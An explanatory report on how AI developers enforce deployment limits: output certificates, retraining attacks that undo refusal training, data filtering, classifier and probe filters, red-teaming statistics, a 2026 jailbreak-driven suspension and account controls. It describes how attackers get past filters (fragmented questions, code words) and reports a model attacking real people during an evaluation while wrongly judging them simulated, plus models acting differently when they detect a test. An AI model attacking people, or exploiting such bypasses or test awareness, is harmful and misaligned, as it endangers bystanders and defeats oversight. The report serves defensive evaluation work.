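The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound. An attacker controls x, but x affects only L. A prompt that makes L more likely to write a forbidden answer also raises the ratio in step 3, which makes VALID more likely to reject that answer. In the paper's example, "The cow drinks milk" is more probable when a user tells the model to repeat it than when a user asks what cows drink, so it is closer to being rejected. The attacker's best option is a prompt that keeps L(y|x) just low enough for acceptance, and the bound already accounts for that.

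L doesn't appear on the right-hand side either, so the bound stays valid much longer than most evidence about a model's behaviour. The firm could rewrite the system prompt or replace L with a newer model without losing the bound, as long as both models split text into tokens the same way. It would only need to remeasure how often VALID rejects good answers.

The bound is useful only if G(y) is small enough to offset 2ᵏᴺ. For an answer of N = 100 tokens, with k = 5 and T = 1, 2ᵏᴺ is 2⁵⁰⁰. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities under G is 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128, then G(y) is 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ and the bound is 2⁻²⁰⁰. At a mean of 2^(−5.5), about 1 in 45, the bound is 2⁻⁵⁰, which is still below one in a quadrillion. Above 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 32, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, since no probability can be higher than 1. The guarantee is also weaker for short answers. At 1 in 45 per token, the bound for a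 ten-token answer is only about 3 per cent.

### Results on medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. For Shakespeare, the forbidden texts included film reviews and an old Bible, which they chose because its language is similar to Shakespeare's. In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. G had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset. Answers to non-medical questions from a general reading-comprehension dataset represented F.

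With k set so that VALID wrongly blocked 10 per cent of permitted answers (the false rejection rate), 95 per cent of the off-topic answers in each of the three tests had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. A domain certificate is harder to get because it depends on the worst answer in the set. For medicine, a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ came with a false rejection rate of 15 per cent when L had one attempt. Allowing five attempts roughly halved false rejections at many settings and made the bound only five times looser.

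Without VALID, the model answered 73.4 per cent of the PubMedQA test questions correctly. The researchers then counted a correct answer only if VALID accepted the test's own written answer to that question. The score fell to 66.7 per cent with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7 per cent with one of 10⁻¹⁰. A deployer might accept the first loss, but the second would make the assistant much less useful.

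A second medical test, drawn from the exam collection MMLU, gave much worse results. The score was 37.1 per cent at ε = 1, where the certificate guarantees nothing, and 14.1 per cent at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers attribute this to differences between the exam text and G's training text, and they expect that training G on similar questions would help. That is plausible, but it suggests that G had learned to recognise PubMedQA answers, which cover a narrow part of medicine. In practice, G's training data define what counts as a health question. A firm whose assistant explains rashes to parents would have to train G on answers of that kind and measure false rejections on them before launch.

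### What the certificate leaves unproved

The proof is sound, but it covers each string separately, and a forbidden answer can have a huge number of versions. An answer with 40 places where either of two wordings would do has about 10¹² versions. If each version is certified to have a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to about 100. Any probability is at most 1, so this total doesn't limit the chance that the model produces one of them. The true chance may still be tiny, but the certificates don't prove it.

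Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this sum, but they suggest that a firm handling ten requests a second and tolerating one forbidden answer a year should aim for an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That is about right for a single string, since ten requests a second come to about 315 million a year. For a set of a million strings, the same certificate allows up to one forbidden answer in every thousand requests, or about 315,000 a year.

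Sampling can't close this gap. The bound summed over all forbidden strings of length N is 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(F), where G(F) is the probability that G generates one of them. With the numbers above, this total is below 1 only if G(F) is below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. A tester who drew a billion texts from G and found none forbidden could conclude only that G(F) is probably below about three in a billion.

Nobody can list all of F either, so the reported domain certificates hold only for the answers in the test set. The researchers left out off-topic answers that could pass as medical, such as "10 million people every year". When they applied VALID to generated answers, they concentrated on those with at least ten tokens. Both choices are reasonable for an experiment, but they exclude some of the hardest cases. Calculating the bound for a new string takes only one run of G, without searching for an attack. A customer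 or regulator could therefore check its own list of forbidden answers before release.

VALID's guarantee comes from its independence from the prompt, but this independence also causes mistakes. In the paper's example, a tax assistant may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but VALID might also accept that answer when a user asks how often to shower. The proposed remedy is to train L to restate the subject in its answers. G is also too crude to reliably distinguish a statement from its opposite, so VALID wouldn't stop a health assistant from recommending a dangerous dose in fluent medical prose.

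A user may also be able to get around the bound over a long conversation. The bound applies to each answer separately, so the user could try to collect a forbidden text in short pieces, for which the guarantee is weakest.

### Later attempts at a guarantee

Several later methods cover whole sets of outputs, but each gives up something that VALID provides. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) is the most similar to VALID. It picks one of k models at random, draws an answer, and uses the overlap between the models' probabilities to decide whether to accept it. If no answer passes after a set number of rounds, the system abstains. Its risk is comparable to that of the safest s of the k models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends this method by identifying and excluding models that are unsafe for a particular task. Agreement between models is a sensible test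 for rare defects, such as a hidden flaw in one of them, but it would do little to keep a health-only assistant on topic, because several general models would agree on how to fill in a tax return.

Other researchers estimate the total probability of harmful output directly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nobody can compute this probability exactly, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, since well-trained models rarely produce harmful text. The paper's method steers the model towards such text to obtain a higher lower bound. This can prove that a model fails at least a certain fraction of the time, but a firm needs a low upper bound to show that a boundary holds.

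*Lumos* (2025) gives upper and lower statistical bounds on the probability of a safe response, using 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards) for each of ten prompts. For the small model Qwen3-4B, this probability was between 0.79 and 1 for the best prompts and between 0 and 0.21 for the worst. These bounds apply to jailbreaks like those in the sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that judge whether outputs are safe, and its test prompts may include jailbreaks. Its guarantees similarly require the mix of prompts, the model that produces the outputs and that model's system prompt to stay the same after release. Although a firm can keep its own system prompt fixed, it can't prevent attackers from changing the mix of attacks.

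### What survives an open-weight release

VALID protects a boundary only while the firm runs it. The acceptance rule, the system prompt and any separate classifiers that screen requests are all outside L, so someone who downloads L's parameters gets none of them. The only limits left are those the developer trained into the parameters, and that person can train them further.

The most familiar of these limits is refusal training, in which a developer trains a finished model to decline certain requests. The model still keeps the knowledge it would need to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this type, including those designed to resist tampering, with a few hundred steps of further training or fewer. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters on a small batch of text.

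Unlearning is meant to remove unwanted knowledge from a model, rather than just train the model to refuse requests for it. One leading technique, RMU, changes the numbers the model computes internally when it processes text. It pushes these numbers in a random direction for text on the unwanted subject and is designed to leave them unchanged for other text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU. It also reports the conclusion that unlearning and refusal training are about equally fragile, because both mostly obscure knowledge that remains in the model.

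Safeguards can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company could therefore remove a safeguard just by adapting an open-weight model to its own documents.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

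A developer does not need to hide knowledge that a model never acquires. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried this with biology relevant to weapons. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and restored those it labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

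The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge.

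The researchers point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run several thousand. Good training data may be harder to get. The test questions and documents used in the study cost more than $200,000 to make.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data, producing roughly the opposite of a health-only assistant. They tried removing whole documents and removing individual tokens, which let them keep the harmless parts of a mixed text. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The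 token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology but showed no detectable loss in more distant subjects.

The filtered models were also harder to retrain. Restoring the largest one to normal performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens as restoring a model treated with RMU, and the advantage grew with model size. After training on examples of refusals, a filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often.

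A developer can run retraining attacks on its own model before release. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the effort needed to restore the capability. If the attack fails, an easier or cleverer one may still exist, and other people can look for it indefinitely after release. These experiments also used fairly small models. The biology study measured knowledge through test questions, which doesn't directly measure whether a model could help make a weapon.

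### Removing a capability and restricting a purpose

In principle, a firm could build a health-only assistant by training a model only on health data. VALID's guide model is close to this, but Emde and colleagues don't use such a model alone because it would perform much worse. In their test on an artificial character-sorting task, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid results 60 to 67 per cent of the time, against more than 91 per cent for the general model. A larger specialist would presumably do better, but a useful health assistant also needs ordinary language, arithmetic and some knowledge of how people live.

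O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In their tests, models that another project had trained with toxic text filtered out weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. Filtering also separates subjects only coarsely. Rathi and Radford found that their models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would find it hard to set different rules for the two.

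Most deployment boundaries restrict who may use a model or for what purpose, rather than what it knows. Removing a model's ability to follow a moving vehicle in aerial video, for example, would hamper traffic studies as well as weapons. A ban on users in unsupported countries has even less to do with the training data, because the same parameters work in every country.

A prompt can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models used it to answer correctly. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied passages. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be able to do much of what its developer tried to prevent.

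On a hosted service, a provider could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. If the provider can identify vaccine researchers, it could then give them help that it withholds from everyone else.

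## Filters around the model and what testing them can show

A company that hosts its own model can also put filters around it. The usual filter is a classifier, a separate model that labels text as permitted or forbidden. Developers can train a classifier to detect almost any subject they can describe and illustrate with examples, and they can retrain it in days without changing the main model. But an ordinary classifier has no mathematical certificate like the one VALID provides. The evidence that it works comes from tests, especially red-teaming, in which people try to make the safeguards fail.

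### How a request passes through the filters

In the basic design, a request goes through four stages:

1. An input classifier gives the request a score. If the score is above a threshold, the service blocks the request.
2. Otherwise the model starts to answer, unless its own training leads it to refuse.
3. An output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it, and cuts it off if the score gets too high.
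4. If either classifier has intervened, the user gets a refusal or a substitute answer.

With a lower threshold, a filter catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more permitted ones, so a developer can always reduce one error rate by raising the other.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier pair of classifiers at Anthropic. Some broke a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to an output classifier that checked the answer without the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. Under one attack, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 to 32 per cent, but under another only to 49 per cent. The researchers therefore expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's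 capability less.

Their remedy is an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed about 50 per cent more computing than the earlier pair. To reduce the cost, they added a cheap first stage called a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it computes a long list of internal numbers, its activations. The probe turns them into an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful:

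p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

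In the final version, the probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then blocks or permits each of those exchanges according to a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they did better together than either did alone.

### The best published results

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of the system by paying outsiders to break them. Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other models graded the answers against a list of expected points. The grading instructions, from the earlier paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also cover whether an answer shows technical understanding and gives concrete steps.

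The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, producing answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. A method that worked on all eight counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
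| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the last version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The original 2025 system refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model. Filters have since become much cheaper and less disruptive to users.

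The evidence that they have become harder to break is weaker. The last version had about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the earlier two. But if all three were equally easy to break, the 14 vulnerabilities would still split at least this favourably for the last version about 15 per cent of the time.

The 0.05 per cent refusal rate comes from a month in which the researchers ran the filter on real traffic to see what it would have blocked. That figure includes any real attacks, so the filter would have wrongly refused at most 0.05 per cent of all requests. But this is an average over all customers, most of whom never mention chemistry. In a separate analysis, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A university biology department could therefore see a much higher refusal rate than the average.

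No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, despite 569,000 attempts. A footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The count of failed attempts was accurate, but it did not show that other people would also fail.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

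In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, which recommends five steps. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they must stop. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, and plans how to reassess them after release. Finally, it argues that the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

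Suppose a firm wants a filter to keep its assistant on health questions. Most users who go off topic will do so by accident or out of curiosity, but a few may want free access to an expensive model and work hard to get it. The firm could set a separate requirement for each group, since a single "robustness" score would mix the two: ordinary off-topic questions must succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, and a skilled attacker must need at least two days to find a reliable way through. It can test the first requirement with a large, varied set of questions, but testing the second takes skilled people and enough time.

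AISI's own results show why it is more realistic to require that safeguards take a certain amount of effort to break than to forbid any failure. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

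### How many clean tests a bound takes

The 3/n rule from the opening section applies to requirements about rates. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) when the failure rate p is small. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n.

Suppose a firm that handles ten requests a second wants to show that it should expect at most one failure a year. It has to show that the failure rate is at most one in 315 million requests, which takes about 946 million tests without a failure. That is more than a thousand times as many as the largest test in the table, and running them at ten a second would take three years.

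The firm can reduce this number considerably if it knows how often users ask for something forbidden. Suppose only one request in 10,000 is off topic. The filter then has about 31,500 chances a year to fail, and about 95,000 off-topic test requests without a failure would support the same claim. An automated test could run that many in an afternoon. But the claim then depends on a forecast of what users will ask, and it no longer holds if off-topic requests become ten times as common.

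Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. For accidental crossings, a firm can nearly meet these conditions by sampling questions from a pilot with real patients.

### Why attackers break the calculation

Red-teamers' tests are rarely independent. A person with an idea for an attack tries it in dozens of wordings, which tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 100,000 attempts consist of 1,000 ideas, each in 100 wordings, and the wording makes no difference. The tester then has only 1,000 independent results, so the bound is 0.3 per cent instead of 0.003 per cent. Red-teaming reports usually give the number of attempts and the hours spent, but not the number of distinct ideas.

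Attackers also choose what to send, so a failure rate averaged over some mix of inputs may not reflect how often they succeed. If one input in a billion gets through, a random user will probably never find it, but an attacker can learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. Once someone has found that input, it may work close to 100 per cent of the time.

An attacker who finds a jailbreak can publish it. If failures are independent, a year with one expected failure will probably have none, one or two. With a published jailbreak, the same filter could have no failures until March and thousands in April. A test before release can't measure the chance of this, because it depends on how many people are looking for jailbreaks and whether they talk to each other.

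Many more people usually look for ways past a filter after release than before it. The last version of Anthropic's filter had 1,736 hours of testing, and a thousand hobbyists would exceed that if they spent two hours each. So red-teaming hours are hard to extrapolate, although they measure resistance to attackers better than the failure rate does. They show roughly how much effort a particular group spent without success, under particular rules and with particular tools.

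### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so filters had to block use of the model's more dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Anthropic's apps sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. By default, developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason.

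Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the report it published with them, concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic (2026) based this on several tests of different kinds:

- In a public competition, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. Two attacks succeeded, each on a single, simpler task.
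- A private competition brought 2,000 submissions and no successes.
- An automated attacker, built from an older Claude model, completed 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks through Fable 5. Through Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards it completed 57 per cent.
- An outside partner sent harmful single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none.
- Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, found a method that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. It needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the safeguards.
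- AISI's red-teamers got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws within a few hours.

The last result is the most informative. The partner that used 30 known jailbreaks measured a success rate of zero, but AISI developed a new one that worked on the same broad type of request within a day. About two days later, AISI had extended its method to tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. The method sometimes produced several malicious steps in a row but couldn't reliably complete long tasks. AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a short test and that the time taken didn't measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

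If the submissions were independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the success rate of a submission in the private competition. The public competition gives a much lower figure, but its participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar filters, rather than Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged that the probes differed between the two models. It also noted that participants couldn't automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. A real attacker might be able to do both.

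Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it didn't think they were perfect. Someone could check that claim before release. AISI's test was too short to confirm it for long tasks, and the filters had already failed on single questions.

### The suspension of June 2026

Soon after the launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A less public report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. It described a way around the safeguards that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

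The US government learned of the report. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control powers. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic described the order that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

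A failure in the limit on which subjects the models would handle had led to a limit on who could use them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so to comply it had to shut off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the finding and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

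A block rate of 99 per cent offers less protection against an attacker who can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Anthropic says the few attempts that get through may not produce answers detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which makes hundreds of attempts riskier for the attacker.

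### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because, in its view, the technique had allowed only routine defensive work and hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos 5. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

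Anthropic also argued that such a finding was unsurprising given the filters' design. It had set them to block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it said the bypass fell within that margin. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the filters activated in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average across all their subjects.

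The government treated the bypass as a matter of national security but explained little. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the concern and that the evidence it had received by 12 June was only verbal. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to some users, the letter focused more on cooperation than on the severity of the flaw, citing progress in the negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

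Government specialists may have been less concerned than the order suggests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If a small, older model can produce the same code, Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing new in that case. The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique, because a few examples can't show what it would have produced on other software. The government could reasonably have wanted to know that before leaving the model available to hundreds of millions of people. But recalling two products is a drastic way to find out,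 and without a published assessment, outsiders can't judge whether officials had a stronger reason.

Both sides lacked an agreed scale. Anthropic has since drafted one with its partners, which rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 on the basis of four factors:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
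- how easily others can find it

If the first factor scores zero, so does the jailbreak. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, that is probably where the Amazon finding belongs.

The scale seems useful for deciding which findings need an urgent response. It is less useful for deciding whether a boundary holds, since a jailbreak's rating can fall without any improvement in the filter. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would rate highly, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. For verification, a developer also needs to count how often the filter permits something it was meant to block.

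Such a count requires a clear list of what the filter should block. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published one with four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, which security professionals do legitimately. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual use as part of the safety margin, but they shouldn't block benign work such as debugging. Finding vulnerabilities counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't find them. A tester must therefore know what rival models can do to decide whether an answer is a failure, and the right decision may change when a rival releases a new model.

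Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The objection is sound as far as testing goes, because no amount of testing could show that a model has no bypasses. A threshold fixed before launch, such as a minimum number of expert hours before anyone completes a prohibited task, would have given both sides a standard for judging the Amazon report.

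### Why results may not carry over to real use

The launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter was in public use for three days. Anthropic then replaced part of it, so the thousands of hours of testing before launch apply only partly to the product that returned in July. The filter changed again in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says that all users may now search source code for vulnerabilities, and that the safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. A June test that counted help with such a search as a failure would give the wrong result in September.

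Changes to the main model matter too, even if the rules stay the same. A probe works on the activations of one particular model, so a developer that replaces or retrains the model has to train a new probe and test it again. Updates can also help the defence by disabling attacks that people have already found, and Trajectory Labs lost five days to one such update.

New tools can weaken a filter by spreading a forbidden task over many steps. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of exploit-writing tasks, the filters intervened in 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs, a firm that spent about 20 hours trying to get the protected model to write ransomware, found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. This helps within one long conversation, but the early pieces may get through, and a product that divides work among several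 agents or sessions might never put enough of them in one place. Testing a filter only in a chat window therefore shows little about how it will perform in such a product.

The rate of wrongful refusals, like the rate of attacks, depends on who uses the system. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for most of their comparisons so that a classifier would refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same settings, two of the systems refused less than half that share of real traffic. But the rate could be above 0.1 per cent for a hospital or a security firm whose ordinary work resembles what the filter blocks. Such a customer can check by running a sample of its own past requests through the filter before launch.

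### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can make results misleading even when the system and its users stay the same. If a model refuses more often when it detects a test, testers will overestimate how often it refuses in real use.

Such recognition appears to be growing. Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). More generally, AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (UK AISI, 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than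 AISI had anticipated.

A model can recognise a test without acting differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognition does affect a model's choices. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity appeared to connect awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But, as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

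A model may also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

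A model may behave differently when it detects a test, but this affects filters less than it affects the model's own refusals. A separate classifier, given the same text and settings, should produce the same score for a tester as for a customer. A probe is less independent because it reads the model's activations, which could differ if the model has detected a test. Reporting results for each layer separately is therefore more informative. Developers can record exchanges in which the model complied with a forbidden request, run them through the classifier alone, and count how many it would have stopped. If the classifier stops 98 per cent of them, and the model refuses most of the requests the classifier misses only during tests, then 98 per cent is a more reliable figure than the higher rate for both layers combined.

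## Controls on who can use a model and from where

A classifier gives the same question the same score whatever country it comes from, so it can't enforce a ban on users in unsupported countries. A developer has to control accounts to enforce that ban, and most of the information it needs comes from outside the conversation.

OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, and it may block accounts that use the API or offer access to it anywhere else. Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic excluded companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025),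 this includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a region.

Anthropic's rules in force since 12 November 2026 base eligibility on where users are and who controls their company, rather than on nationality, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). On that description, a Chinese citizen living in Paris can be eligible, while an American living in Shanghai is not.

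### What each control observes

| Control | What the service observes | What it infers | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A secret string sent with each request | The customer who received the key sent the request | Someone stole, shared or rented the key |
| Network location | The internet address a request comes from | The user's country | A proxy in another country passed the request on |
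| Payment | A card and the bank that issued it | The customer's country and perhaps name | The card is virtual or stolen |
| Company ownership | Registration papers and the customer's own statements | Who controls the company | A shell company hides the owner |
| Identity check | A government document and a selfie | An eligible person uses the account | The document is fake, or its owner lets someone else use the account |
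| Age estimate | A face, or patterns in how someone uses the product | Whether the user is an adult | People of the same age look and behave differently |
| Approved-customer list | A login belonging to a listed customer | An approved person is doing approved work | An employee or contractor shares access |

Ownership can be hard to determine even when nobody lies. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36 per cent of the Singapore firm, which is below Anthropic's threshold. But the Beijing company controls the firm through the holding company, so Anthropic's broader wording on control would probably exclude the firm. To apply either test, a developer needs to know the whole chain of owners, and it may have to rely on the customer for that information.

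Several weak signals can together provide strong evidence if users find it hard to fake them all, but some of Anthropic's opponents routinely do fake them all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the company linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Each account can look like a household customer in a supported country to a service that checks only these signals.

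A valid API key reveals even less about its user. The same report describes extortionists who broke into companies and stole their keys for AI services. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and every request carried a real customer's valid credentials.

### One account, many users

Most of these controls give a developer information about the account rather than the person using it. Anthropic investigated one account that used a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers in the United States. It turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

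Resellers also sell access to Claude to AI companies that want to train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers.

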